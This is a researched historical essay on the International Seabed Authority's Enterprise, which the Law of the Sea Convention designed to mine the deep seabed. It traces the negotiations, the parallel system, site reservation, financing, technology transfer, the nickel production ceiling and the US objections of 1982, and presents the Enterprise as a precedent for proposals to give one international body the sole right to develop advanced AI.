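# The International Seabed Authority's Enterprise as a precedent for an exclusive international AI developer

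## Why did states plan an international seabed miner?

The Enterprise is an international public company that governments created on paper in 1982, through the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention), to mine the deep ocean floor for the benefit of all countries. It has never mined anything. It belongs to the International Seabed Authority (the Authority), the treaty body in Jamaica that regulates mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the Convention calls "the Area". Some people now propose giving one international body the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. The Enterprise is one of the few precedents they can study, because states seldom try to build an international body that does an industry's work itself.

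### Nodules and the early forecasts

Polymetallic nodules (manganese nodules in older texts) are small lumps of metal compounds that precipitate onto the ocean floor. They lie loose on the bottom, mostly several kilometres down, so a miner would rake them up and lift them to a ship. In *Results of the Third Law of the Sea Conference 1974 to 1976*, Elmer Staats (1977), the US Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, gave their average content as 25 per cent manganese, 1.25 per cent nickel, 1 per cent copper and 0.22 per cent cobalt. The *Challenger* expedition had found nodules in the 1870s, but for most of a century they interested mainly oceanographers.

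Commercial interest grew with estimates from the 1960s. The most influential came from John Mero's book *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* (1965), and many diplomats first heard them in a speech recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). Mero calculated that the nodules of the Pacific alone held 14.7 billion tons of nickel, enough for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of world consumption, while known reserves on land would last about 100 years. The nodules held enough cobalt for 200,000 years and enough copper for 6,000, compared with 40 years for each on land. Some metals were supposedly accumulating in new nodules faster than the world used them. Mero put the cost of mining, shipping and processing at about $28.50 per ton of nodules and the gross value of the recoverable metal at $40 to $100, a margin of roughly $11 to $71 per ton.

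These figures seem to have received less scrutiny than they deserved. Estimates in the same speech for the total weight of nodules in the Pacific ranged from 90 billion to 1.7 trillion tons. Mero's figure for manganese alone was 358 billion tons, about four times the low estimate for the nodules' entire weight, so the reserve figures only make sense if the total is near the top of the range. The metal grades in the speech were also the highest anyone had measured, at 2.4 per cent for nickel and 2.1 per cent for cobalt. Ten years later, Staats's averages were about half of that for nickel and a tenth for cobalt.

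The speech called commercial exploitation "imminent" and mentioned a prototype mining submersible, then under construction, that would work at depths of up to 4,000 metres. Staats reported that by 1977 several companies were testing equipment but nobody was mining commercially. Opening a single mine site would cost an estimated $300 million to $600 million in 1975 dollars, and companies did not want to spend that much without a clear legal right to the site. The forecasts proved wrong, for reasons that became clear only later. But the people who negotiated the Convention's mining rules mostly argued as if seabed mining would soon produce great wealth, and their positions are hard to understand without that expectation.

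### Pardo's speech and the common heritage principle

The speaker in 1967, Maltese UN ambassador Arvid Pardo, worried mainly about who would end up owning the ocean floor. A 1958 treaty gave coastal states rights over the resources of their continental shelf, which it defined as extending to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, to wherever the depth of water still allowed exploitation. Read literally, this definition moved the shelf's limit outward whenever new technology made deeper water exploitable. A state with good enough submersibles could arguably claim the seabed far out into the ocean.

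Pardo therefore expected states to race for minerals and for military sites on the undersea mountain ranges, then claim the surrounding waters to protect their installations. He also warned that unrestricted national mining would cap prices for countries that depended on exporting the same metals. A member of the US House of Representatives had already asked why Malta was in such a rush. According to the UN General Assembly record, Pardo answered that governments ought to consider international control "before events take an irreversible course".

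According to Egede and Charles (2021), in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction*, Pardo wanted the General Assembly to declare the seabed beyond national jurisdiction a common heritage of mankind, and wanted a "special agency" to hold it as trustee on behalf of states. He did not want the Assembly itself to be the trustee, because he thought the technologically advanced states would never accept a trustee in which small states had the same vote as large ones. Egede and Charles also conclude that Pardo overestimated how soon mining would begin.

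The Assembly set up a standing Seabed Committee in 1968 and passed two resolutions that shaped what followed. In Resolution 2574, of December 1969, it asked the UN Secretary-General for a detailed study of an international body with power to regulate and control seabed mining. In one part of that resolution, usually called the moratorium resolution, it declared that states and companies should refrain from exploiting the Area until an international regime existed. In Resolution 2749, the Declaration of Principles of December 1970, it proclaimed the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind and called for a treaty to put the idea into effect. Neither resolution bound states as a treaty would, but developing countries soon treated them as if they did. In 1972 Kuwait's delegate complained that certain states were already operating in the Area in breach of both.

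Pardo's list of what the principle required included a ban on national appropriation, use for peaceful purposes only, open scientific research, protection of the marine environment, and exploitation in the interest of mankind with particular regard to poor countries. Most of this became part of the Convention. Under Article 137, no state may claim any part of the Area. Article 140 requires that mining benefit mankind as a whole, with special consideration for developing states, and that the Authority share the financial benefits equitably. Other articles cover peaceful use, research and the environment. In Article 311, the member states also agreed never to amend the basic principle.

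States agreed on the principle of common heritage but not on what it meant. Egede and Charles point out that lawyers still disagree about whether it means common ownership or only common management, and in the 1970s a great deal of money seemed to depend on the answer. The US government accepted the phrase "common heritage" but held that it left intact every state's existing right to exploit the high seas, as Staats recorded. Most developing countries took it to mean that the nodules were common property. A mining company would owe the world some share of the proceeds under the American reading, but would need the consent of the nodules' common owners under the other.

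Neither reading settles who should do the mining. The Secretary-General wrote in a June 1969 study, reprinted in the International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the “Enterprise” under the United Nations Convention* (2002), that the principle was compatible with several kinds of international body and did not by itself require one with exclusive rights. Sweden's delegate likewise noted in 1974 that the Declaration of Principles gave no guidance on who should exploit the Area.

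States agreed fairly early on the Authority's political organs. It has an Assembly where every member state has a seat, a smaller Council that carries out policy and takes executive decisions, and a secretariat of permanent staff. By 1972 delegations were close to consensus on having all three, though they still fought over the size of the Council and the voting rules. They had not settled whether the Authority should also have an organ that mined the seabed itself.

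### A licensing office, a single operator, or both

Negotiators worked on that question in the Seabed Committee until 1973 and then at the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982). They considered three models.

The most limited proposals called for an international body that would register or license miners but own no mining equipment itself. Under a French proposal of 1970, a state that wanted to collect nodules would register with an international organization but get no exclusive right to the site. The United States and Britain preferred licences. Under the US draft treaty of August 1970, an international authority would license and inspect all mining. President Nixon had said in May that substantial royalties should go to international purposes, particularly aid to developing countries. Britain wanted the licences to go only to member states, which would then license companies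 under their own laws.

In 1971 thirteen Latin American and Caribbean states proposed a single operator instead of a licensing system. According to the International Seabed Authority's history, their 45-article draft was the first to use the term "the Enterprise". The Authority would explore and mine the Area itself through an organ called the Enterprise, which would do the technical, industrial and commercial work alone or in joint ventures with companies sponsored by states. Trinidad and Tobago's delegate, who introduced the draft, called licences inconsistent with the common heritage. The article on the Enterprise's structure contained only a placeholder in brackets.

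The Latin American draft proposed an operator monopoly, in which one body alone may carry out an activity, rather than a regulator that licenses others to do so. Private companies could take part without being licensees. A study that the Secretary-General submitted in 1970 explains the difference between a licence and a service contract. A licensee works on its own account, while a company with a service contract is an agent that does a job for a fee, or perhaps for a share of the output, and the minerals remain the property of the international body. The draft's sponsors knew that the Authority could not start alone, and planned to rely on service contracts and joint ventures in the early years.

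Under the third, mixed model, the Authority would issue licences and also mine for itself. In 1972 Poland suggested an organization that would begin small and take on more functions as needed. Denmark wanted to reserve areas for the Authority and for countries that did not yet have the technology. Nigeria proposed that the Authority first license others, save its share of the profits, and use the money to start mining later.

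Iran's delegate reported in 1971 that more than 31 states favoured a comprehensive body, about 13 a regulatory one and about 12 a licensing one. Developing countries' positions then hardened. Tanzania had supported mining by both the Authority and others in March 1971, but in 1974 its delegate told the conference in Caracas that it now wanted the Authority to mine alone. That August the Group of 77, the negotiating bloc of developing countries, proposed a common text under which the Authority would directly conduct all exploration, mining and related scientific research. The Authority could hand certain tasks to companies or other bodies, but only on terms that ensured its "direct and effective control at all times".

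In May 1975 the chairman of the conference's seabed committee circulated an informal draft that adopted the Group of 77's main position. Under the draft, the Authority would conduct activities in the Area directly, and states or companies could take part only through contracts or joint ventures under its control. This was probably the closest the operator monopoly came to becoming treaty law, but the draft was only a basis for further talks.

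### The case for a single operator and the case against

Developing countries' argument for an international miner began with ownership and money. Under a licence, the operator owns the ore once it has left the seabed. Mexico's delegate argued at Caracas that this gave part of the common heritage to others and deprived the Authority of its main source of revenue. Peru had complained in 1971 that under the licensing drafts, the fees would go first to administration, research and other costs, and developing countries would share whatever was left.

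This argument is not very strong if it is only about revenue. A licensing body can set a high royalty, and if it charges on output, it gets paid even in years when the miner loses money. West Germany's delegate argued much the same in 1973, saying that the international body should levy an adequate charge "without itself assuming the economic risks of deep-sea mining".

Control was the more serious concern. Tanzania's delegate said history had shown that owners see the wealth from their resources only when they control the means of production. Chile feared that a few large consortia would quickly occupy the best part of the Area. The licensing states' proposals partly addressed Chile's fear. Britain offered to limit the area that any one state could exploit at a time. The Soviet Union, which also wanted licences, would have capped the number per state and set aside parts of the richer zones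 for countries that could not yet mine.

Mineral exporters also wanted control over production. Kuwait wanted the international body to enforce a ceiling on the output of minerals that the world already had in surplus, and Ghana's delegate argued that only direct exploitation by the Authority could properly regulate production and marketing. This argument has some merit, because a single seller can hold metal back in a way that competing licensees will not. Chile and Peru, both prominent supporters of the single operator, exported copper and so had an interest in limiting supply. Such limits threatened importers like the United States, which bought most of its cobalt, manganese and nickel abroad. Staats thought that American seabed mining could reduce or even end this dependence, but under an international monopoly with power over output, the United States would still have had to buy from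 others.

Developing countries also wanted to learn the seabed mining business. The Latin American draft would have obliged the Authority to train and employ their nationals and to give priority to putting processing plants on their territory. Peru's delegate saw the scheme as a way to end the existing division of labour between rich and poor countries. Japan countered that a monopoly Enterprise would have to rely on experts from developed countries, and that others would learn little from watching them. It argued that states would acquire the skills only by mining themselves or in partnership with those that already knew how. This objection was awkward for supporters of a single operator, because their plan for the early years depended on outside contractors.

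The Soviet Union also objected that an Authority without ships or technology would have to hire the big private companies, which would work for it only if it guaranteed their profits. The Authority would hold the legal monopoly, but a few capitalist monopolies would control the mining in practice. Poland, too, warned that such companies might dictate their terms. Peru replied that the Authority would bring the minerals to the partnership, and that it would lack money and technology only for as long as the industrialized countries chose to withhold them. That may well have been true, but it also meant that the single operator needed help from the states that opposed it.

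Some of the doubts were about efficiency. Japan expected a costly bureaucracy that would leave less profit to share. Nigeria, itself a developing country, said that exclusive exploitation by the Authority would delay effective mining for many years, but also that pure licensing would send the benefits to a few.

Investors' main objection was that the Group of 77's text let the Authority decide whether to admit any outside companies at all. A firm about to spend several hundred million dollars wanted a right to its site that no majority in an international assembly could refuse or withdraw. The US government therefore insisted on what Staats called "nondiscretionary access", meaning that the Authority would have to give a contract to any applicant that met the treaty's conditions.

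Peru's delegate had argued at Caracas that an Authority that mined in competition with licensed companies "would obviously not survive". Anyone who wanted to persuade the developing countries to accept a mixed system as a compromise had to explain how the Enterprise would get the money, equipment and mine sites to compete.

### The offer of 1976

Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, offered a compromise on seabed mining in stages. Oelsner (1975), in *Kissinger Offers a Plan to Let Poor Nations Benefit*, reported the first offer for the *New York Times* in August 1975. Kissinger made a fuller offer in a speech in New York on 8 April 1976. Kissinger (1976), in *The Law of the Sea*, compared the oceans with the colonial territories of the nineteenth century, when the imperial powers took a fifth of the world's land in less than a generation. He said the United States could survive an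 open contest for the seabed better than other nations and might gain from it in the short run, but everyone would lose in the end.

The State Department's *Telegram 85109 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* set out the terms and told ambassadors how to present the speech. The United States would not accept exclusive rights for an international authority, but it would accept an Enterprise that mined "under the same conditions as other producers". Each company applying for a contract would present two mine sites. The Authority would pick one for the company and keep the other for itself or for developing countries. All seabed miners would pay a share of revenue to the international community, chiefly for the poorest countries. Exporters were offered a temporary limit on seabed production, tied to the growth of the nickel market, and some of the revenue would help countries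 that seabed mining had harmed. The telegram suggested that the embassies in Lima and Santiago draw attention to these provisions for exporters.

Even if the United States could do well without a treaty, part of its reason for offering so much lay outside mining. The same negotiation covered the right of ships and aircraft to pass through straits such as Gibraltar and Malacca, and Kissinger told the audience in New York that the United States attached "the utmost importance" to that principle. He also said that nations would not accept a partial solution. That presumably gave the developing majority some leverage over seabed mining, even though they had little technology to bargain with, because they also had votes on all the other issues.

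The April offer gave the Enterprise sites but no money or machines. In May 1976 the committee chairman revised the draft treaty so that the Authority could mine directly and states and companies could mine "in association with the Authority". When the conference met again in August, the two sides were no closer to agreement. Supporters of the single operator submitted a paper that reserved all mining to the Authority, either through the Enterprise or in forms of association that the Authority chose, and they rejected a parallel system. Several industrialized countries backed a rival paper that required the Authority to grant a contract within 90 days to any qualified applicant with no competitor. Another paper, which stressed the interests of the socialist states, would have guaranteed states a right to mine and kept the Authority's own area no larger than theirs.

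During that session Kissinger made a new offer that supplied the missing terms. The committee chairman, Paul Engo, summarized it in a September 1976 report that the International Seabed Authority's history quotes at length. The United States would agree to a way of financing the Enterprise so that it could begin mining at the same time as states and private companies, or nearly so. It would also accept treaty provisions on technology transfer, so that the industrial states' lead would shrink over time. In return, states and private firms would have permanent, guaranteed access alongside the Enterprise. Kissinger also suggested a conference to review the system, perhaps every twenty-five years. If the conference failed to agree on an alternative, the parallel system would continue.

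Engo called the offer "extremely helpful" and asked for details. He also noted that many delegations still wanted an Enterprise that could one day become the sole exploiter of the seabed, and the idea of a review allowed them to keep hoping for this. Others saw little progress. Barkenbus's *Seabed Negotiations* describes the session as a return to polarization after some tentative steps toward accommodation, with one likely result being pressure in the US Congress to abandon the talks and pass a national mining law.

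The developing countries nevertheless moved toward the trade. One statement in the UN conference papers admits that the Authority did not have the power to distribute the technology, and that on this matter "pragmatism has prevailed over idealism". The next complete draft of the treaty, in July 1977, outlined the bargain. It reserved some areas for the Enterprise and developing countries and left others to states and companies under contract. It also included a special fund to pay for the Enterprise's first mine site, provisions on acquiring technology, and a review conference. Delegations spent five more years negotiating the details.

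The 1982 Convention adopted a compromise known as the parallel system, in which the Enterprise would mine alongside states and companies that held contracts with the Authority. An applicant for a contract would survey enough seabed for two mine sites, and the Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing states. Developing countries had asked for an international monopoly on mining, which was the common position of the Group of 77 for a few years in the mid-1970s. They gave up that demand before 1982 in exchange for promises of money, technology and sites, so the Convention never gave the Enterprise the sole right to mine.

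## How was the Enterprise meant to work?

The Enterprise was designed as a mining company with a 15-member board, first refusal on half of each area that its competitors applied to mine, and starting capital from every member state. Article 170 of the Convention (United Nations, 1982) made it the organ through which the Authority would mine the Area directly and transport, process and sell the minerals. Most of the detail is in Annex III, which set the terms for everyone who wanted to explore or mine, and Annex IV, the Enterprise's own statute. The 1994 Agreement later cancelled or rewrote many of these clauses, and the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints in italics the provisions of Part XI that no longer apply.

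### Control

Under the United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise*, a Governing Board of 15 people would direct operations. The Assembly would elect them for four-year terms on the Council's recommendation, taking geographical distribution into account. Members would serve in a personal capacity, take no instructions from any government, and decide by majority with one vote each. Neither seats nor votes would depend on financial contributions, so a state that supplied a quarter of the capital would have no right to a seat.

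The Assembly would elect a Director-General as chief executive for a renewable term of up to five years, after the Board had nominated a candidate and the Council had recommended them. The Director-General would hire and dismiss staff and attend Board meetings without a vote. The Enterprise would keep its own accounts and could sign contracts, own property and go to court. Neither the Enterprise nor the Authority would be liable for the other's debts.

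Two political bodies stood above the Board. The Assembly, where each member state has one vote, set general policies. The Council issued directives by a two-thirds majority and had to approve the Enterprise's total borrowing by a three-fourths majority. Large investors had a somewhat better position on the Council than on the Board. Of the Council's 36 seats, Article 161 set aside four for states among the eight biggest investors in seabed mining and four for large consumers or importers of the metals. If all 36 members voted, these eight would have needed five more votes to block a directive and two more to block the borrowing.

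Article 2 of the statute gave the Enterprise autonomy in its operations, within the limits of those policies and directives. The Board could approve the annual budget, buy equipment and negotiate joint ventures, but it could not open a mine by itself. For each project it had to submit a plan of work, which the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 15 experts, reviewed before the Council decided. If the Commission recommended approval, the plan passed unless a Council member objected within 14 days. If a member objected and conciliation failed, the Council could reject the plan only by consensus. Without the Commission's support, the plan needed a three-fourths majority in the Council. Contractors faced essentially the same procedure. No rule set the boundary between directives and daily operations, so the Enterprise's independence would have depended a good deal on how often the Council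 chose to intervene.

Article 1 of the United Nations statute required the Enterprise to operate on "sound commercial principles", and later articles explain some of what this meant. To buy goods or services, the Enterprise normally had to invite tenders and choose the bid with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. It could prefer suppliers from developing countries only to break a tie. It had to sell its metals without discrimination and could not offer "non-commercial discounts", so it could not sell copper or cobalt cheaply to poor countries. Those countries were to gain from the profits instead. The Assembly would decide how much net income the Enterprise kept in reserve, and the rest would go to the Authority.

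However, the duty to act commercially was "subject to this Convention", and Article 150 lists aims that an ordinary mining company would not have. One is to protect developing countries from a fall in the price of the metals they export. A successful Enterprise would have increased the supply of those metals and tended to lower their price, so the Authority's own company could have harmed some of the states the Authority was supposed to protect. The negotiators dealt with this mainly by limiting how much anyone could mine.

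### Mine sites

Article 8 of Annex III required each applicant to offer two mine sites. The area did not have to be continuous, but the applicant had to divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hand over all its data on both. The Authority then had 45 days to choose which part to reserve, and the applicant could mine the other.

The applicant had good reason to divide its area into parts of equal value, because the Authority chose which part to take. Suppose that a company expects a total profit of $200 million from its area. If it splits the area into parts worth $120 million and $80 million, the Authority takes the better part and the company keeps $80 million. If the parts are equal, the company keeps $100 million, which is the most it should expect from any split. Macmillan's *Divide-and-Choose*, part of a mathematics textbook, uses the seabed rule to introduce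 this very old method of fair division, although in its version the Enterprise chooses rather than the Authority.

The method is less reliable when the applicant knows more than the Authority. Suppose the two parts look equal in the data, but the company has private reasons to think that one is worth $140 million and the other $60 million. If the Authority in effect picks at random, the company still gets $100 million on average, so it gains nothing by hiding the difference and takes on more risk. It does gain if it can predict the choice. If the company knows that the Authority goes by metal content, for instance, it can draw the line so that the richest nodules lie where the ground is too rough for mining machines, and expect to keep the flatter part. More generally, according to the Macmillan text, it is better to choose than to divide when neither party knows the other's preferences,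 but a divider who knows them may have the advantage.

Presumably for this reason, the applicant had to submit its maps and samples for both parts, with figures for the nodules' abundance and metal content. The Authority could take another 45 days if it wanted an independent expert to check that the data were complete. Article 8 did not provide for a second survey at sea.

The rule spared the Enterprise the cost of finding a site. A scheme for "pioneer investors", the states and companies that had begun work before the Convention was in force, gives a rough idea of that cost. To qualify, an investor had to have spent at least $30 million by 1983, with 10 per cent of it spent on locating, surveying and evaluating a mining area (Broadus and Hoagland, 1984, *Conflict Resolution in the Assignment of Area Entitlements for Seabed Mining*). This implies a minimum of $3 million for the survey. Actual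 surveys may well have cost more, but even several times that sum would have been small beside the $300 million to $600 million that Staats had reported for opening a mine. The Enterprise probably stood to gain more from its competitors' judgement than from the money it saved, since each reserved area would be one that an experienced company had thought good enough to make up half of its application.

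The conference set out the pioneer scheme in Resolution II, which the United Nations (2025) reprints with the Convention. The scheme gave the Enterprise some help before the Authority existed. A Preparatory Commission, which was to draft the Authority's first rules, could ask a pioneer to explore the reserved half of its area too. The pioneer would later recover these costs with 10 per cent annual interest. Pioneers also had to train people the Commission selected.

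The Enterprise had first refusal on every reserved area. It could postpone its decision until a developing state, or a company that such a state sponsored and controlled, asked to mine the area. It then had to decide within a "reasonable time". If it went ahead in a joint venture, it had to offer developing states a chance to take part. The Enterprise could also apply for any other part of the Area without having to offer a second site.

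Separate limits kept any one state from taking too much of the remaining seabed. Under Article 6 of Annex III, the Authority could reject an application for a nodule site if the state making or sponsoring it already held 2 per cent of the seabed open to contractors. It could also reject an application that would bring the state's holdings above 30 per cent of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around the new site. These limits did not apply to the Enterprise.

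### Money

The Enterprise would need capital as well as a mine site. In a 1969 study reprinted in the International Seabed Authority's history, the UN Secretary-General thought that mineral development by an international agency might require about $100 million. By 1977 the estimates were several times higher. The United Nations' *Alternative means of financing the Enterprise* (1976) listed possible sources of money, including the Authority, voluntary contributions from states, and borrowing. The 1982 statute allowed all three, but they were unlikely to be enough at the start. The Authority would have little income until mining began, and few banks would lend hundreds of millions of dollars to a company with no assets and no track record.

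Article 11 of the statute therefore obliged the member states to finance one complete operation, including transport, processing, marketing and the first administrative expenses. The Preparatory Commission was to work out the amount. States would lend half of it without interest, in proportion to their shares of the UN's regular budget. The Enterprise would borrow the other half, and states would guarantee that debt in the same proportions.

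If a mine cost $1 billion, each half would be $500 million. A state assessed at 25 per cent would lend $125 million and guarantee another $125 million, though the guarantee would cost it nothing unless the Enterprise defaulted. A very small state assessed at 0.01 per cent would lend $50,000 and guarantee the same amount.

Each state had to deposit promissory notes, which are written promises to pay, for its full share of the loans within 60 days of the Convention's entry into force, or within 30 days of joining if that was later. The Enterprise would cash the notes as it needed the money. The notes were irrevocable, so a government that changed its mind could not withhold the money just by leaving it out of the next year's budget.

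Because states would have charged no interest, their loans to the Enterprise could have been largely gifts. The Enterprise had to repay its commercial lenders first, and the statute set no deadline for repaying states, leaving the schedule to the Assembly. If the state in the example got its $125 million back after 20 years, and could otherwise have earned 10 per cent a year, the repayment would be worth only about $19 million at the time of the loan. About 85 per cent of the loan would then be, in effect, a grant.

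The money for the first mine also depended on the largest contributors joining. If a country assessed at 25 per cent stayed out, the Enterprise would be short of $125 million in loans and $125 million in guarantees. The Assembly had to consider any shortfall at its first session and adopt measures by consensus, so the remaining members would all have had to accept any new burden. The statute did not automatically raise their shares.

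Article 10 required the Assembly to exempt the Enterprise from payments to the Authority and let it keep all its income until it became self-supporting, for up to ten years from the start of commercial production. After that, it would owe the same payments as contractors, or their equivalent.

The exemption was valuable because contractors had to pay a lot. Under Article 13 of Annex III, they had to pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of the contract. During production, they could pay 5 per cent of the market value of their metals for ten years and 12 per cent afterwards. Alternatively, they could pay a smaller charge, generally 2 per cent at first and 4 per cent later, plus a share of their profits that rose with the rate of return.

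Suppose a contractor on the profit-sharing scheme has invested $400 million in the mining side of its business and earns a $100 million profit from it in a year, a return of 25 per cent. In the first period, before it has recovered its investment with interest, it pays 35 per cent on the first $40 million, 42.5 per cent on the next $40 million and 50 per cent on the last $20 million, a total of $41 million. In the second period, the rates are 40, 50 and 70 per cent, and it pays $50 million. An equally profitable Enterprise in its exempt years would owe neither payment and could spend the money on a second mine.

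### Technology

In the early 1980s a new entrant could not easily buy a complete system for collecting nodules several kilometres down. The companies developing such systems were the Enterprise's future competitors. Article 5 of Annex III required every contractor, if the Authority asked, to sell the Enterprise the technology it was using.

The contractor's duty to share its technology applied only if the Enterprise found that it could not get the same technology, or something equally efficient and useful, on the open market on fair and reasonable commercial terms. The Enterprise would then negotiate a licence or some other arrangement with the contractor, also on fair and reasonable commercial terms. The Enterprise was entitled only to non-exclusive use, so the contractor kept its technology and could go on using it. "Technology" covered specialized equipment and know-how, including manuals,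 designs, training and technical advice.

Many contractors would also have used equipment that belonged to somebody else. A company might, for example, have designed its own nodule collector but rented its pumping system from an engineering firm. If neither was for sale on the open market, the company would have had to offer the collector to the Enterprise and obtain the engineering firm's written assurance that the firm would supply the pumps to the Enterprise on the same basis if the Authority asked. Without that assurance, the company could not have used the pumps in the Area. The rule therefore affected firms that had no contract with the Authority.

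If the two sides disagreed about the price, either could go to commercial arbitration. If the arbitrators found the contractor's offer unfair, the contractor had 45 days to improve it before the Authority could act. Penalties for breaking the undertakings ranged from fines to loss of the contract. Developing states that wanted to mine a reserved area could invoke the same duty, but only against the contractor that had surveyed the area, and only if the Enterprise had not already asked that contractor for technology.

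The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production, so any delay in starting production would keep its competitors bound for longer.

The duty also seems to have had a gap. It applied to technology for "activities in the Area", which Article 1 of the Convention defines as exploration and exploitation. Read literally, this excludes the plants on land that turn nodules into metal, even though the Enterprise was supposed to process its nodules as well as mine them.

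Another provision in the same article partly filled this gap. If the Enterprise could not obtain suitable technology for recovery and processing in time, the Council or the Assembly could call together the states that were mining, the states that sponsored miners, and others with access to the technology. This group had to take "effective measures" to make the technology available on fair and reasonable commercial terms, and each state in it had to take "all feasible measures" within its own legal system. This would have made governments responsible for the result, although a government could presumably have argued that its law gave it no feasible way to make a private company sell.

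### The ceiling on nickel

Article 151 limited nodule mining by capping only the amount of nickel that miners could recover. Nodules contain their metals in fairly fixed proportions, so the nickel cap also limited how much copper, cobalt and manganese miners could recover.

Nobody could begin commercial production without an authorization for a stated annual tonnage of nickel, and the Authority had to keep the total authorized tonnage within a ceiling. The ceiling would apply during an interim period that began five years before the first commercial mine was due to open. The period would last 25 years, or less if a review of the system or a new commodity agreement came first.

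The ceiling followed the growth in world nickel consumption. The Authority would fit a trend line to the latest 15 years of consumption figures, which smoothed out booms and slumps. Seabed miners could supply all of the trend growth from the five years before mining began, and 60 per cent of the growth after that. If T is the trend value for a year and the first mine is due to open in 1995, the ceiling for the year 2000 is:

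(T in 1994 − T in 1989) + 0.6 × (T in 2000 − T in 1994)

Suppose, for illustration, that trend consumption is 700,000 tonnes in 1989 and grows by 4 per cent a year. It reaches about 852,000 tonnes in 1994 and 1,078,000 tonnes in 2000. The first bracket is then about 152,000 tonnes and 60 per cent of the second is about 136,000 tonnes, so the ceiling is roughly 287,000 tonnes. Producers on land would keep the market they had in 1989 and get 40 per cent of the growth after 1994.

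If trend growth was below 3 per cent a year, the Authority would calculate the ceiling as if it were 3 per cent, but the ceiling could not exceed the actual trend growth since the year before the interim period. Seabed miners could therefore take all of the growth when growth was slow, but no more.

From this total, the Authority had to reserve 38,000 tonnes of nickel a year for the Enterprise's initial production. At Staats's average nickel content of 1.25 per cent, the Enterprise would have had to raise about three million tonnes of nodules a year, even if no nickel was lost in processing. No single plan of work could exceed 46,500 tonnes of nickel. The table applies these rules to the same illustrative market at two rates of growth, with figures in tonnes of nickel per year.

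| | 4% growth, 1995 | 4% growth, 2000 | 1% growth, 1995 | 1% growth, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for all seabed mining | 172,000 | 287,000 | 43,000 | 81,000 |
| Left for others after the Enterprise's 38,000 | 134,000 | 249,000 | 5,000 | 43,000 |
| Contractors' mines of maximum size that would fit | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The reservation mattered a great deal only if the market grew slowly. At 4 per cent growth, two contractors could open mines of the maximum size in the first year, and a third could open a slightly smaller one. At 1 per cent, the Enterprise could open its mine, but almost nothing would be left for a contractor. Even five years later, there would not be quite enough for one mine of the maximum size.

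Resolution II in the United Nations edition further favored the Enterprise in the allocation by entitling it to authorizations for two mine sites, including the one that the 38,000 tonnes were for. The pioneer investors had priority over everyone except the Enterprise. Once each pioneer had an authorization for its first mine, applications for reserved areas went first whenever fewer reserved areas than other areas were in production.

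### How close was this to a monopoly?

The Enterprise also had some legal protection. Governments could not expropriate or requisition its property, and creditors could not seize it before a court had given final judgment. But the Enterprise lacked the Authority's general immunity from lawsuits, so people could sue it in member states where it had an office, had issued securities or otherwise did business. It had to obey local law there and would have to negotiate tax exemptions with its host countries.

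Its main privileges, compared with the position of a contractor, were these:

| | The Enterprise | A contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | First refusal on reserved areas; could apply elsewhere without offering a second site; no limit on holdings | Gave up half of the area it surveyed; limits on each state's holdings |
| Capital | Interest-free loans and state guarantees for a first mine | Its own money and ordinary borrowing |
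| Payments to the Authority | None for up to ten years of production | Due from the start of the contract |
| Technology | Could require contractors to sell | Had to sell on request |
| Nickel | 38,000 tonnes reserved, and authorizations for two mines | A share of what remained under the ceiling |
| Legal position | Immunity from expropriation; possible tax exemptions | No special immunity under the Convention |

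Member states could also give the Enterprise further incentives without offering them to anyone else.

The Enterprise had no power over its competitors. The Authority alone granted contracts, and under Annex III it had to approve any application that met the published requirements. It could refuse only on listed grounds, such as an earlier claim to the same area, a risk of serious environmental harm, or a state's excessive holdings. This was close to the guaranteed access that the United States had demanded in the 1970s. A contractor then had security of tenure under Article 153 and the exclusive right to the minerals at its site, so the Enterprise could not mine there. Nor could the Enterprise set a contractor's output or prices. For its own mines, it needed the Council's approval and a production authorization. If the Enterprise turned down a reserved area, a developing state could take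 that area.

In the illustrative nickel market, the Enterprise's 38,000 tonnes would have been 22 per cent of permitted seabed production in 1995 with 4 per cent growth, and 88 per cent with 1 per cent growth. In the 1 per cent case, no full-sized competitor could have started that year. Slow growth could therefore have left the Enterprise almost alone on the seabed for a time, even though no rule gave it exclusive rights. It still would not have controlled the price of nickel, because its output would have been only 4 or 5 per cent of world consumption in either case.

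Article 155 of the United Nations text also allowed the system to be changed later, through a stronger review than the one Kissinger had suggested in 1976. A conference would meet 15 years after commercial production began, and if it had not reached agreement after five years, three-fourths of the member states could adopt amendments to the system of mining. Once three-fourths had ratified the amendments, they would bind all members, but they could not affect rights under existing contracts. The conference had to preserve "the prevention of monopolization of activities in the Area", but the text did not define monopolization, so governments could still disagree about whether the requirement ruled out a monopoly held by the Authority's own company.

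## What did industrialized states object to, and what did they get in 1994?

In the summer of 1980 the seabed negotiations seemed almost finished. Paul Engo, who still chaired the conference's seabed committee, called the latest package the best available basis for a compromise. Then Ronald Reagan defeated Jimmy Carter in the US presidential election. Shortly before the 1981 session, the new administration announced a review of the whole draft treaty and stopped negotiating until the review was done (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne 2002, *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*). It also reassigned most of the diplomats who had been negotiating (*Why Did the United States Reject the Convention?*).

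The treaty might have been in trouble under Carter too. Leigh Ratiner, who advised the US delegation under Reagan and had earlier worked as a Washington lobbyist, said the Senate would never have approved the text as it stood in January 1977. But Reagan's officials disliked it more than Carter's had. Ratiner said many of them saw the draft as "kicking the United States in the teeth", because it didn't guarantee a seat on the Authority's Council to a country that consumed about a quarter of the world's raw materials.

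### The refusal of 1982

Reagan announced the result of the review on 29 January 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). He said most of the draft treaty was acceptable, but the seabed part had to meet six objectives: (1) not deter the development of seabed minerals; (2) guarantee access for qualified companies and prevent "monopolization of the resources" by the Enterprise; (3) give the United States a say that reflected its interests and financial contributions; (4) allow no amendment to bind the United States without its approval; (5) set no other undesirable precedents for international organizations; and (6) be likely to win Senate approval, which ruled out compulsory transfer of private technology and funding for national liberation movements. Reagan promised to support ratification if the conference met these objectives.

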